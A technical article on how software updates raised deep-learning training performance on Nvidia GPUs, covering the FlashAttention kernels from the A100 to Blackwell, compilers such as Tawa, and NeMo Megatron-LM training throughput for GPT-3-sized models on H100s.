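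Over the same seven months, Nvidia's table shows gains of 7% for ResNet-50, close to Dell's figures, but 26% for BERT. The software changes that Nvidia describes explain little of that 26%. Sequence packing applied only to large clusters in v2.0, so the only BERT improvement Nvidia lists for a single server is the GELU fusion, worth 2–4%. Inspur says that it also tuned data preparation, communication between GPUs and the training settings, and its server may have had a higher power limit. Dell's 3.55% to 9.30% is the better guide to what an A100 owner could have gained on BERT in those months by updating only the software.

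## FlashAttention on the A100 and the H100

BERT processes at most 512 tokens at once, and attention makes up only a small part of its arithmetic. In language models that process thousands of tokens, attention can take almost half the training time, because the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. FlashAttention is a series of kernels that compute attention with much less memory traffic. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) described the first version, and three more have followed. Most tests of these kernels change one kernel and keep the GPU and number format fixed, so they measure gains on the same hardware more cleanly than MLPerf does. The developers ran nearly all of these tests themselves.

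| Version | Published | GPU it was tuned for | Fastest 16-bit result (TFLOPS) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | A100 | – | 30–50% (forward pass) |
| FlashAttention-2 | July 2023 | A100 | 230 | 73% |
| FlashAttention-3 | July 2024 | H100 | 740, later 840 | 75%, later 85% |
| FlashAttention-4 | March 2026 | B200 (Blackwell) | 1,613 | 71% |

### Why ordinary attention is slow

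For every token, each attention head works with a query, a key and a value, which are lists of *d* numbers. The number *d* is the head size. The head compares a token's query with the keys of all tokens, and uses the results as weights to average the values. For a text of *N* tokens, the queries, keys and values form three *N* × *d* matrices, Q, K and V. The output O follows in three steps:

S = QKᵀ ÷ √*d*

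P = softmax(S)

O = PV

S contains a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one:

weight = exp(score − *m*) ÷ *ℓ*

Here *m* is the largest score in the row, and *ℓ* is the sum of exp(score − *m*) over the row. Subtracting *m* does not change the weights, but it keeps the exponentials from growing too large for the number format.

The ordinary implementation runs a separate kernel for each step. The first kernel writes S to HBM, the second reads S and writes P, and the third reads P and writes O. With 8,192 tokens, a head size of 128 and 16-bit numbers, S takes up 128 MiB per head, while Q, K, V and O together take up 8 MiB. S is too large for the A100's 40 MB cache.

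Writing and reading both S and P moves 512 MiB, which brings the total traffic to 520 MiB. Moving that much data takes at least 267 microseconds on an 80 GB A100 SXM. The two matrix multiplications need about 34 billion operations, which would take only 110 microseconds at peak throughput. The arithmetic intensity is 63 operations per byte, far below the A100's roofline ridge point of 153. If a kernel moved only the necessary 8 MiB, the intensity would be 4,096.

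Simply fusing the three kernels does not solve the problem. Softmax needs the maximum and sum of a whole row before it can produce the first weight, and a full row block of scores may not fit on the chip. In training, the backward pass also uses P again, so ordinary code has to keep it in HBM.

### Computing softmax block by block

FlashAttention divides the matrices into blocks small enough for an SM's shared memory, a technique known as tiling. It keeps a running maximum and a running sum for each query, so it never needs a whole row of scores at once. Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, credits this "online softmax" to a 2018 paper by Maxim Milakov and Natalia Gimelshein. In the second version, the kernel handles each block of queries as follows:

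1. Load the queries from HBM. For each query, set *m* to minus infinity, and *ℓ* and the output *O* to zero.
2. Load the next block of keys and values, K*ⱼ* and V*ⱼ*, and compute the scores S*ⱼ* on the chip.
3. Update the three running quantities:

 *m*ₙₑw = the larger of *m* and the largest score in the new block

 *ℓ*ₙₑw = exp(*m* − *m*ₙₑw) × *ℓ* + the sum of exp(S*ⱼ* − *m*ₙₑw)

 *O*ₙₑw = exp(*m* − *m*ₙₑw) × *O* + exp(S*ⱼ* − *m*ₙₑw) V*ⱼ*

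4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining keys and values. Then divide *O* by *ℓ* and write the result to HBM.

The factor exp(*m* − *m*ₙₑw) corrects the earlier results when a later block contains a larger score. For example, if a query has the scores 2 and 1 in the first block and 4 and 3 in the second, then after the first block *m* is 2 and *ℓ* is 1 + e⁻¹, or 1.368. The second block raises *m* to 4, so the kernel multiplies the old sum by e⁻², which gives 0.185, and adds 1 + e⁻¹ for the new scores. The result is 1.553, the same as the sum over all four scores with a maximum of 4.

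The output is therefore exact, apart from rounding. The rounding error can be smaller than in ordinary code, because the intermediate results stay on the chip in 32-bit precision. Shah and colleagues compared 16-bit kernels with a 64-bit reference and found that a standard implementation had 1.7 times the error of FlashAttention-2 and FlashAttention-3.

In the backward pass, FlashAttention loads blocks of Q and K again and recalculates the weights instead of reading P from memory. The second version stores one number per query, *L* = *m* + log *ℓ*, and calculates each weight as exp(score − *L*). In the example with 8,192 tokens, these numbers take up 32 KiB per head in 32-bit precision, compared with 128 MiB for P. The recalculation adds one matrix multiplication to the backward pass, for a total of five, compared with two in the forward pass.

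Memory traffic stays above the 8 MiB minimum because the kernel loads some blocks many times. Dao and colleagues proved that ordinary attention needs on the order of *Nd* + *N*² accesses to HBM, while FlashAttention needs on the order of *N*²*d*² ÷ *M*, where *M* is the size of the on-chip memory. For long texts, the saving grows with *M* ÷ *d*². About 100 KB of on-chip memory holds 50,000 16-bit numbers, so this ratio is about 12 for a head size of 64 and about 3 for a head size of 128. These ratios ignore constant factors. Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can improve on FlashAttention's order of memory traffic for every size of on-chip memory.

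### First results on the A100

Dao and colleagues timed the forward and backward passes of attention in a medium-sized GPT-2, a language model with 1,024-token texts and a head size of 64:

| | Ordinary attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| HBM traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

The new kernel did 13% more arithmetic but ran 5.7x as fast because it raised utilization. Earlier researchers had often tried to speed up attention by approximating it with fewer operations, but many of those methods saved no time because they did not account for memory traffic. In tests on one A100, some approximations began to outpace FlashAttention only at sequence lengths between 512 and 1,024 tokens.

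FlashAttention's speedup over a whole training run depended on the software it replaced. Training GPT-2 small on eight A100s took 2.7 days with FlashAttention, compared with 4.7 days with Nvidia's Megatron-LM (a 1.7x speedup) and 9.5 days with the Hugging Face library (3.5x). Megatron-LM was faster than the Hugging Face library partly because it already fused softmax with masking, the step that hides some tokens from others.

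FlashAttention's speedup was even smaller over Nvidia's BERT code for MLPerf v1.1. Dao and colleagues trained BERT in 17.4 minutes on eight A100s, compared with 20.0 minutes for Nvidia's code. Each figure is an average of ten runs, which varied by about 1.5 minutes. FlashAttention saves less time on short texts like BERT's, and Nvidia had already written a fused attention kernel. Dao and colleagues started from fused attention code in Nvidia's Apex library.

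Lower memory use also let developers train on longer texts, which could produce a better model but only a modest gain in speed. GPT-2 small trained 1.3x as fast with FlashAttention on 4,096-token texts as with Megatron-LM on 1,024-token texts, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 17.5 instead of 18.2.

### FlashAttention-2

Dao found that on the A100, the first version of FlashAttention reached 30–50% of peak throughput in the forward pass and 25–35% in the backward pass, while good GEMM kernels reached 80–90%. FlashAttention-2 made three main changes.

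The simplest change was to do less arithmetic outside the Tensor Cores. The A100 can perform only 19.5 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, one-sixteenth of its rate for 16-bit matrix operations. FlashAttention-2 divides the output by *ℓ* once, at the end, instead of after every block as the first version did.

A larger problem was that long texts left many SMs idle. Like Nvidia's early BERT kernel, the first version assigned only one thread block, a group of threads that runs on a single SM, to each text and attention head. With 16 heads, one long text therefore kept only 16 SMs busy. FlashAttention-2 also divides each text's queries into blocks and assigns a thread block to each, much as Nvidia had done for MLPerf v1.1. With 128 queries per block, a text of 8,192 tokens gives 64 thread blocks per head, or 1,024 across the 16 heads. Dao credits Phil Tillet with bringing this idea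 to FlashAttention, in a version written in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU kernels.

Dao also changed how the threads within a block share the work. GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps. In the first version, four warps each took a quarter of the keys and values. They then had to write partial outputs to shared memory, wait for one another and add up the results. In the second version, each warp takes a quarter of the queries and produces its part of the output alone.

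Together these changes made attention 1.7x to 3.0x as fast as the first version on an 80 GB A100 SXM. The forward pass reached up to 73% of the GPU's peak throughput and the backward pass up to 63%.

Both versions can also save work in language models that predict the next token. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so nearly half of the attention scores are unnecessary. FlashAttention-2 skips blocks that contain only unnecessary scores, which makes it 1.7x to 1.8x as fast as computing every score.

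### From a faster kernel to a faster model

Doubling the speed of attention does not double the speed of training, because the model's other operations take as long as before. Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when a part that takes up a share *p* of the time becomes *s* times as fast:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

If attention takes 20% of a model's running time and becomes twice as fast, the model runs 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1) = 1.11x as fast. Even if attention took no time, the speedup would be only 1.25x.

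Dao's measurements of GPT-style models on eight A100s show how much text length matters. Speeds are in TFLOPS per GPU, and the gains are calculated by dividing those speeds.

| Model size and text length | No FlashAttention | First version | FlashAttention-2 | Gain from first to second | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | 142 | 189 | 196 | 1.04x | 1.38x |
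| 2.7 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | 149 | 189 | 205 | 1.08x | 1.38x |
| 1.3 billion parameters, 8,192 tokens | 72 | 170 | 220 | 1.29x | 3.06x |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 8,192 tokens | 80 | 175 | 225 | 1.29x | 2.81x |

If the new kernel was twice as fast as the old one in each case, Amdahl's law implies that attention had taken about 7–16% of the training time with 2,048 tokens and about 45% with 8,192. Each improvement to attention also reduces how much the next one can speed up training. With 8,192 tokens, doubling attention's speed cuts its share of the training time from 45% to 29%, so doubling it again would make training only 1.17x faster.

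Total gains reached about 3x in the 14 months between the two publications, but they apply to long texts. Dao describes 2,048 tokens as the standard limit of the period, so 1.38x is the more realistic gain for a model that developers would already have trained with ordinary attention.

Dao reports a top training speed of 72% MFU. His formula counts all the attention scores, including the half that the model does not need, because earlier papers did. For a 2.7-billion-parameter model with GPT-3's proportions (32 layers and a width of 2,560), counting only the necessary half would lower the figure to about 60%. The speedups in the table would not change, because every column counts the scores the same way.

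### FlashAttention-3 and Hopper's asynchronous hardware

FlashAttention-2 ran on the H100 without changes, but reached only about 35% of the chip's peak. Dao measured up to 335 TFLOPS for the forward and backward passes together, and predicted another 1.5x to 2x from code that used the H100's new instructions. FlashAttention-3 achieved this a year later, running 1.5x to 2.0x as fast as FlashAttention-2 in the forward pass and 1.5x to 1.75x as fast in the backward pass.

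The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which followed the A100's Ampere generation. Hopper's Tensor Memory Accelerator (TMA) copies blocks of data between HBM and shared memory, and the single thread that starts a copy can continue with other work. Hopper's Tensor Cores are also asynchronous. A group of four warps, called a warpgroup, starts a matrix multiplication with the WGMMA instruction and can do other calculations until it needs the result. The Tensor Cores read their inputs directly from shared memory.

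FlashAttention-3 uses these features through warp specialization, in which different warps of a thread block do different jobs. Producer warps load keys and values into a ring of buffers in shared memory, while consumer warps do the computation and mark each buffer as free once they have used it. The producers can therefore load later blocks while the consumers work on the current one. Because starting a copy takes few registers (the storage closest to the arithmetic units), FlashAttention-3 reassigns most of the producers' registers to the consumers.

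Softmax also has to overlap with the matrix multiplications. At a head size of 128, the forward pass performs 512 matrix operations for each exponential, but the H100 performs matrix operations about 256 times as fast as exponentials. The exponentials therefore take half as long as the matrix multiplications. If the two ran in turn, the Tensor Cores would be busy for at most two-thirds of the time.

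Shah and colleagues overlapped softmax with matrix multiplication in two ways. In "pingpong" scheduling, one warpgroup computes softmax while another uses the Tensor Cores, and then they swap. This raised the speed from 570 to 620–640 TFLOPS in one test. Within each warpgroup, the kernel also starts to calculate the next block of scores before it has finished softmax for the current block. Holding both blocks takes more registers, which limits their size.

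Shah and colleagues measured each technique's contribution by switching them off one at a time. The complete kernel ran at 661 TFLOPS, compared with 582 without the overlap inside a warpgroup and 570 without warp specialization. Both reduced versions were about 1.6x as fast as FlashAttention-2 at a similar sequence length, so the switch to Hopper's instructions probably accounts for more of the gain than either scheduling technique.

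The next table gives the forward-pass speeds in TFLOPS that Shah and colleagues measured on an H100 SXM, with a head size of 128 and no masking. The Triton and cuDNN kernels also used Hopper's instructions.

| Tokens | Ordinary attention | FlashAttention-2 | Triton | cuDNN | FlashAttention-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 74 | 232 | 314 | 514 | 482 |
| 2,048 | 119 | 324 | 412 | 646 | 678 |
| 16,384 | out of memory | 364 | 451 | 681 | 760 |

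FlashAttention-3 was about 2.1x as fast as FlashAttention-2 at all three sequence lengths. But it was 6% slower than Nvidia's cuDNN at 512 tokens and only 12% faster at 16,384, so H100 owners who used cuDNN's attention kernel already had most of the improvement before FlashAttention-3 came out.

Shah and colleagues timed the attention kernel, not the training of whole models. By Amdahl's law, a 2.1x faster kernel would speed up training by 1.12x if attention took 20% of the training time, and by 1.31x if it took 45%.

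FlashAttention-3 reached a top speed of 740 TFLOPS in the first version of its paper, in July 2024, and 840 TFLOPS in the later conference version. The higher figure is for a head size of 256. At a head size of 128, the top speed in the later version was 760 TFLOPS. The larger head size doubles the matrix work per exponential, which makes it easier to overlap softmax with that work.

### Attention in FP8

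FlashAttention-3 can also run the forward pass in FP8, which increases speed by lowering precision. The July 2024 paper reported close to 1,200 TFLOPS, and the conference version about 1,320. The latter figure is 1.57x the 16-bit speed under the same conditions and 67% of the FP8 peak. The gain is below the theoretical 2x partly because FP8 does not speed up the exponentials.

Two techniques limit the loss of accuracy. One gives each block of numbers its own scale factor. The other multiplies Q and K by the same random orthogonal matrix, which leaves QKᵀ unchanged but spreads unusually large values over many entries. Shah and colleagues tested both on artificial data in which 0.1% of the entries were likely to be very large. Together the techniques made the error 2.6 times smaller than in a simpler FP8 method. Removing the random matrix eliminated nearly all of the improvement, while removing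 the separate scale factors made little difference. The error was still almost 50 times that of the 16-bit kernel, and Shah and colleagues left the effect on large-scale training for future work.

### What the A100 could not use

The A100 has no TMA, no WGMMA instructions and no FP8 arithmetic, so it did not benefit from FlashAttention-3's main improvements. The loss was small because FlashAttention-2 already ran at 73% of the A100's peak, and matching the best GEMM kernels would have made it at most 1.23x faster. The H100 gained more in 2024 because its attention kernel had started far below the chip's peak.

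The H100's advantage over the A100 in attention also depends on the software version. In 2023, with FlashAttention-2 on both chips, the best forward-pass speed was 230 TFLOPS on the A100 and 364 on the H100, a ratio of 1.6x. FlashAttention-3 on the H100 raises the ratio to 3.3x, close to the 3.2x difference in peak 16-bit throughput.

### FlashAttention-4 and Blackwell

Code tuned for one GPU generation can also fail to run on the next. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) note in *FlashAttention-4* that FlashAttention-3 does not run on the B200, a Blackwell data-center GPU, because Blackwell does not support Hopper's matrix instructions. FlashAttention-2 does run on the B200. FlashAttention-4 is a new design for the B200 and the related GB200.

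Each SM of a B200 performs 8,192 16-bit matrix operations per clock cycle, twice as many as on the H100, but still only 16 exponentials. For a block of 128 queries and 128 keys with a head size of 128, the matrix work and the exponentials each take 1,024 cycles. Faster matrix kernels alone would therefore not speed up the forward pass.

FlashAttention-4 usually computes 10–25% of the exponentials on the SM's ordinary arithmetic units. It writes each exponential as a power of two and splits the exponent into a whole number and a fraction. The whole number only changes the exponent bits of the result, and a short polynomial approximates two raised to the fraction. The polynomial's largest relative error is about 0.009%, far below the 0.4% that rounding to BF16 can cause.

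The kernel also skips most corrections to the running output. It keeps using the old maximum until a new score exceeds it by a factor of more than 256 after exponentiation. The final division still gives the right output because the sum and the output use the same reference value.

In the backward pass, shared memory is the main limit. Reading and writing it takes 3,328 cycles per block, while matrix multiplication takes 2,560. Blackwell lets two thread blocks cooperate on one matrix multiplication, with each loading half of one input, which reduces the shared-memory time to 2,688 cycles.

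FlashAttention-4 reached 71% of the B200's 16-bit peak. Its forward pass was 1.1x to 1.3x as fast as cuDNN 9.13 and 2.1x to 2.7x as fast as a Triton kernel. Nvidia then added many of the same techniques to cuDNN. In their blog post *FlashAttention-4*, the developers write that the latest cuDNN is about as fast as their kernel.

In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) replaced the running maximum with a fixed value where possible, which eliminates the repeated corrections. Across 24 test cases on a B200, their kernel was on average 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4. The forward pass was 13% faster without masking but 1.5% slower with it.

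A scheduling method from FlashAttention-4 also speeds up attention on Hopper GPUs. When tokens attend only to earlier ones, blocks of queries near the end of a text involve the most work. The usual order leaves them until last, so a few SMs are still busy when the others have finished. On an H200, starting with those blocks sped up ordinary attention by 4–8% and a variant in which eight query heads share keys and values by 7–14%. Zadouri and colleagues write that the method works on all GPU generations, but they give no figures for the A100.

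### Compilers that generate similar kernels

FlashAttention-2 appeared three years after the A100's launch, and FlashAttention-3 more than two years after Nvidia announced the H100. Part of the delay arose because such code is hard to write. *Tawa* (Chen, Gaburov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fast Hopper kernel often needs over a thousand lines of hand-tuned code even for a basic GEMM, and that small mistakes in coordinating the warps can make the program hang.

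Tawa, a compiler developed at Cornell University and Nvidia, adds warp specialization to ordinary Triton programs. The programmer only has to switch on an option. Tawa traces the dependencies between calculations, then has producer warps load data and consumer warps do the arithmetic. The warps share buffers marked full or empty. Producers may write only to empty buffers and consumers may read only from full ones, so neither can act too early.

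On an H100, Tawa's 16-bit attention kernel ran at up to 96% of FlashAttention-3's speed and was 1.21x as fast as standard Triton. In FP8, it ran at up to 89% of FlashAttention-3's speed and was 1.11x as fast as Triton. By these figures, FlashAttention-3 was about 1.3x as fast as Triton in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 1.7x on long sequences in the 2024 tests. Triton had probably improved in the meantime, although the test conditions also differed.

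For GEMM, Tawa averaged 1.01x the speed of cuBLAS in FP16 and 1.06x in FP8. Chen and colleagues report that adding their optimizations to a basic Triton kernel raised its throughput nearly sevenfold, from 104 to 718 TFLOPS. That kernel was unusually slow, and Tawa averaged 1.13x the speed of tuned Triton kernels in 16-bit GEMM.

Chen and colleagues tested Tawa only on the H100 and left full support for Blackwell to later work. Tawa's option has no effect on an A100 because the compiler relies on the same Hopper features as FlashAttention-3. Other researchers have used language models to write attention kernels, and one such paper, *CuBridge* (2026), includes tests on both the A100 and the H100.

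## Training a GPT-3-sized model on H100s through 2024

A faster attention kernel speeds up only part of a training run. Patel and Nishball measured how a year of updates to the whole software stack changed training speed. They trained a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 128 H100s, using successive 2024 versions of NeMo Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for training large language models. Each training step covered 256 texts of 2,048 tokens each, or about 524,000 tokens in total. Four copies of the model, each spread across 32 GPUs, processed different texts.

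| | BF16, January | BF16, December | FP8, January | FP8, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFU | 34% | 54% | 29.5% | 39.5% |
| Useful TFLOPS per GPU | 336 | 534 | 584 | 782 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 312 | 495 | 541 | 724 |
| Cost per million tokens | $1.27 | $0.80 | $0.72 | $0.542 |

The study gives the MFU figures and the FP8 costs. The other values follow from the H100's peak speeds, the MFU formula (about 1.08 trillion operations per token for this model) and the study's price of $1.42 per GPU-hour. Patel and Nishball report throughput gains of 57% in BF16 and 34% in FP8, though dividing the rounded BF16 figures gives 59%.

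The price per GPU-hour is the same at both dates, so the cost per token fell only because throughput rose. Training on 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI did for the original GPT-3, would have cost $218,000 in FP8 with the January software and $162,000 with the December software. The BF16 gain alone is about as large as the speedup a GB200 needs to offset its 1.6x higher ownership cost.

### Why FP8 is faster at a lower MFU

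In December, FP8 training had a lower MFU than BF16 but processed 1.46x as many tokens per second, because the H100's peak throughput is twice as high in FP8. FP8 reached 39.5% of 1,979 TFLOPS, or 782 TFLOPS, while BF16 reached 54% of 989, or 534.

If FP8 exactly doubled the speed of matrix multiplication and changed nothing else, Amdahl's law implies that matrix multiplication took about 63% of the BF16 running time. The other 37%, which included normalization, communication and weight updates, would make up 54% of the FP8 running time.

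FP8's speed advantage over BF16 shrank from 1.74x in January to 1.46x in December because BF16 training improved more over the year, probably because the BF16 kernels had started further below their limit. A team that trained in BF16 with the January software and in FP8 with the December software would have seen a 2.3x speedup, the product of a 1.59x gain from higher utilization and a 1.46x gain from lower precision. The team could have switched to FP8 in January without new software.

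### How tensor parallelism splits a matrix

GPT-3's weights take up 350 GB in BF16, more than four H100s can hold, and training needs more memory for gradients and other data. NeMo Megatron-LM therefore splits the model in two ways. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs a different set of layers. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices in each layer among GPUs in the same server, which exchange data over Nvidia's fast NVLink connections.

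In each layer, the feed-forward block multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies the GELU function and multiplies the result by a matrix B. With four GPUs, the software cuts A into four groups of columns and B into four matching groups of rows:

Y = GELU(XA₁)B₁ + GELU(XA₂)B₂ + GELU(XA₃)B₃ + GELU(XA₄)B₄

Each GPU calculates one of the four terms on its own. The GPUs then add their terms in an operation called an all-reduce, which leaves the full result on every GPU. In attention, each GPU similarly handles a quarter of the heads and a quarter of the rows of the matrix that combines the heads' outputs, and a second all-reduce adds the results.

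Patel and Nishball split each layer across four GPUs, rather than all eight in an H100 server, because a four-way split gives each GPU matrix multiplications with higher arithmetic intensity. GPT-3's layers are 12,288 values wide, so the inner dimension K of the attention output multiplication is 3,072 on each GPU with a four-way split and 1,536 with an eight-way split.

The table compares the two splits for one text of 2,048 tokens. The times are theoretical minimums for one layer's forward pass in BF16, assuming arithmetic runs at peak speed and NVLink at its full 450 GB/s in each direction. They also assume the common ring method, in which each of *t* GPUs sends 2(*t* − 1) ÷ *t* times the size of the result.

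| | 4 GPUs | 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Inner dimension K | 3,072 | 1,536 |
| Arithmetic intensity (operations per byte) | 1,117 | 819 |
| Arithmetic time (milliseconds) | 1.88 | 0.94 |
| Communication time (milliseconds) | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The advantage of the four-way split probably comes more from communication than from the efficiency of the arithmetic. Going from four GPUs to eight halves the arithmetic on each GPU, but the result they have to add up stays the same size, and communication time rises from 18% of arithmetic time to 42%. The eight-way split also has a shorter inner dimension, which leaves less arithmetic per output tile to make up for the fixed time the kernel spends starting the tile and writing out its result. Arithmetic intensity alone does not explain the advantage, because its value for both splits is far above the H100's ridge point of 295.

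Similarly, FP8 can halve the arithmetic time, but communication takes as long as before if the GPUs still exchange 16-bit results.

The four-way split also increases idle time, because it requires eight pipeline stages instead of four. GPUs in later stages sit idle at the start of each step until the first text reaches them. Nvidia's published settings for this layout reduce the idle time by giving each GPU six separate groups of two layers. With 64 texts per model copy, the idle time makes each step about 1.8% longer, compared with 0.8% for four stages.

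### Faster kernels and communication

Patel and Nishball credit part of the improvement to fused cuDNN and cuBLAS kernels, which use Hopper's WGMMA instructions. Nvidia's accounts of its MLPerf entries give some figures for how much changes to these libraries improved H100 performance.

In June 2023, Nvidia reported that cuBLAS changes had made BERT training 5% faster. The library had better rules for choosing GEMM kernels, and it could now fuse a GEMM with GELU on the H100, as Nvidia had already done on the A100. New cuDNN convolution kernels for the H100's Tensor Cores sped up ResNet-50 by 5%. In November 2024, Nvidia added more flexible tile choices for Hopper to cuBLAS and improved data locality, so kernels read more of their data from nearby memory.

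Some kernel improvements also changed the number format. In June 2024, Nvidia fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 70B using FP8 attention from cuDNN, which made training on eight GPUs 15% faster, partly because of the lower precision.

The newer NCCL routines, which need fewer SMs, help most when communication runs at the same time as arithmetic. If communication takes 16 of the H100's 132 SMs, a GEMM running alongside it has 116 left and takes about 14% longer. If communication needs only four, the GEMM takes 3% longer. The slowdown can be greater if the GEMM's tiles need an extra round with fewer SMs available.

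For the newer GB200, Nvidia moved some of this traffic onto copy engines, which are separate circuits that transfer data, to free even more SMs for arithmetic.

### How representative the 57% gain is

The runs used Nvidia's benchmarking scripts on Eos, an H100 cluster that Nvidia owns. Nvidia describes these scripts as tuning guides as well as tests, so the results show what a well-configured cluster can achieve. Cloud customers may get lower performance. Patel and Nishball had earlier found that one of Google's H100 cloud services reached about 10% lower MFU than average for models of around 70 billion parameters.

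The choice of baseline probably has a larger effect. By January 2024, large H100 deployments were about eight months to a year old, so the study doesn't include any earlier gains. But its January software was slower than the best code Nvidia had at the time. In November 2023, Nvidia reported 797 TFLOPS per H100 for the same model in MLPerf, 36% above the study's January FP8 result.

Some of that difference comes from the size of the run. The MLPerf entries used at least 512 GPUs, and in Nvidia's tests from late 2024, a 512-GPU configuration with larger batches was 7–15% faster per GPU than the study's 128-GPU layout. If the same was true a year earlier, a gap of about 19–28% would remain after accounting for this. Much of the study's 34% FP8 gain may therefore reflect general releases reaching the speed of code that Nvidia had already written for MLPerf.

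Nvidia reached 836 TFLOPS per GPU on Llama 2 70B with an early version of the January 2024 NeMo release, using eight H200s, which have the same arithmetic peak as the H100. The test was easier because the model fit in a single server and the H200 has more memory, but the result also suggests that the low January baseline was partly specific to GPT-3 and its 128-GPU layout.

Nvidia's MLPerf entries provide a steadier series for GPT-3 because they all ran tuned code on 512 H100s. Training took 64.3 minutes in June 2023 and about 10% less time in November 2023. By June 2024, performance was 27% higher than in June 2023, at 904 TFLOPS per GPU, and by November 2024 it was 1.3 times the June 2023 level. Throughput therefore rose by roughly 17% between November 2023 and November 2024, about half of the study's FP8 gain over a similar period. Nvidia elsewhere puts the gain from NeMo software in 2024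 at 25%.

Nvidia achieved one of the MLPerf improvements with a software setting that shifted power from the H100's cache to its SMs. Training GPT-3 kept the Tensor Cores so busy that the chip's power limit held down its clock speed. The setting allowed a higher clock speed within the same limit, which made training 4% faster without a faster kernel.

The next table shows how the H100's gains varied across MLPerf Training tasks. The results are all Nvidia's own, and those in each row used the same number of GPUs.

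| Task | Period | H100s | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Late 2022 to June 2023 | 8 | 17% |
| ResNet-50 | Late 2022 to June 2023 | 8 | 8.4% |
| 3D U-Net | Late 2022 to June 2023 | 8 | 8.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | Late 2022 to June 2023 | 8 | 6.1% |
| DLRM-DCNv2 (recommendation) | June to November 2023 | 128 | 57% |
| Stable Diffusion (image generation) | November 2023 to June 2024 | Several sizes | Up to 80% |
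| GPT-3 175B | June 2023 to November 2024 | 512 | About 30% |
| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | June to November 2024 | 8 | Almost none |

As on the A100, the largest gains came soon after a task joined the benchmark. DLRM-DCNv2 and Stable Diffusion were both in only their second round. Nvidia sped up DLRM-DCNv2 mostly by removing delays on the servers' CPUs, so customers whose software lacked those delays would have gained less.

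### PyTorch users and other training runs

Many developers train with PyTorch's own tools instead of NeMo Megatron-LM. Patel and Nishball write that NeMo usually has performance features that PyTorch lacks, and they urge Nvidia to bring each one to PyTorch within a month. They did not test PyTorch, so the 57% does not measure what PyTorch users gained in 2024.

An earlier Nvidia test shows how much the method of dividing a model among GPUs can affect training speed. Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), a popular method in PyTorch, stores a share of each layer's weights on every GPU and gathers them when the layer runs. In NeMo, a 20-billion-parameter model trained with FSDP at 78% of the speed of NeMo's usual methods on eight H100s, and at 96% on 128.

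Meta's training of Llama 3 405B is a point of comparison from outside Nvidia. According to Patel and Nishball, Meta reached 41% MFU in BF16 on about 16,000 H100s, while their own runs of the same model with Nvidia's software reached around 54% on 576 to 2,304 GPUs. The 1.3x difference cannot be credited to newer software alone, because Meta's cluster was at least seven times larger.

### Remaining headroom and results after 2024

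A training run at 54% MFU would be 1.85x faster if it reached the H100's BF16 peak. If good GEMM kernels reach 80–90% of peak, and all other work is eliminated or overlaps with them, the maximum speedup is 1.5x to 1.7x, and the H100's power limit lowers it further.

Nvidia's later results suggest that little of this headroom was easy to recover. The table gives FP8 training speeds in tokens per second per H100, taken from Nvidia's *Performance Benchmarks* for the July 2024 release of NeMo and from its *Performance* pages for later releases.

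| NeMo release | GPT-3 175B, 128 GPUs | GPT-3 175B, 512 GPUs | Llama 3 8B, 8 GPUs | Llama 3 70B, 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 716 | 825 | 12,273 | 1,524 |
| September 2024 | 747 | 845 | 13,443 | 1,557 |
| December 2024 | 794 | 850 | 14,064 | 1,633 |
| February 2025 | – | 866 | 14,201 | 1,662 |
| April 2025 | – | 824 | 13,812 | 1,621 |
| July 2025 | – | – | 14,340 | 1,663 |
| April 2026 | – | – | – | 1,633 |

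The 128-GPU column uses the same number of GPUs, text length, batch size and four-way tensor split as the study. Speed in that column rose 11% in the second half of 2024, and Nvidia's September figure is roughly halfway between the starting and ending speeds. With 512 GPUs and larger batches, the gain was only 3%. Nvidia's December speed of 794 tokens per second is about 10% above the 724 implied by the study, and neither source explains the difference.

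Progress then nearly stopped. Llama 3 8B's training speed rose 15% between July and December 2024, but only another 2% by Nvidia's July 2025 release. Patel and Nishball found only a slight improvement for this model between November 2024 and April 2025. Some updates slowed training. In Nvidia's April 2025 results, the three models ran 2–5% slower than in its February results with the same settings.

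Llama 3 70B was no faster in Nvidia's April 2026 release than in December 2024, despite a larger batch and a different pipeline layout. The largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, ran at 326 tokens per second per GPU in Nvidia's June 2026 release, compared with 327 in February 2025. These results do not show whether the H100 had reached a practical limit or Nvidia's engineers had shifted their focus to Blackwell. By August 2026, Nvidia's tables no longer included the H100.

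Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, had more room to improve. In Nvidia's results, DeepSeek-V3's training speed on 1,024 H100s rose 46% between July and September 2025, from 887 to 1,297 tokens per second per GPU. Nvidia also cut the number of pipeline stages from 16 to 8, so the gain reflects a better layout as well as any faster code. After the gain, training still reached only about 17% of the H100's peak FP8 throughput.

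Qwen3 30B, a smaller model of this type, sped up from 5,113 to 9,058 tokens per second per GPU between two releases in early 2026 with the same listed settings. But it had run at 10,494 in September 2025, in a version that let the software drop some tokens to balance the load. Part of the 1.77x gain may therefore come from fixing an earlier slowdown.

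## Serving engines: vLLM and SGLang on the A100 and H100

Text generation uses much less of a GPU's computing capacity than training does, unless the GPU processes many users' requests each time it reads the model's weights. A serving engine groups these requests into batches and manages their memory. Two widely used open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, both date from 2023. Their developers ran many of the tests below, and the largest speedups are measured against baselines that few people would use today.

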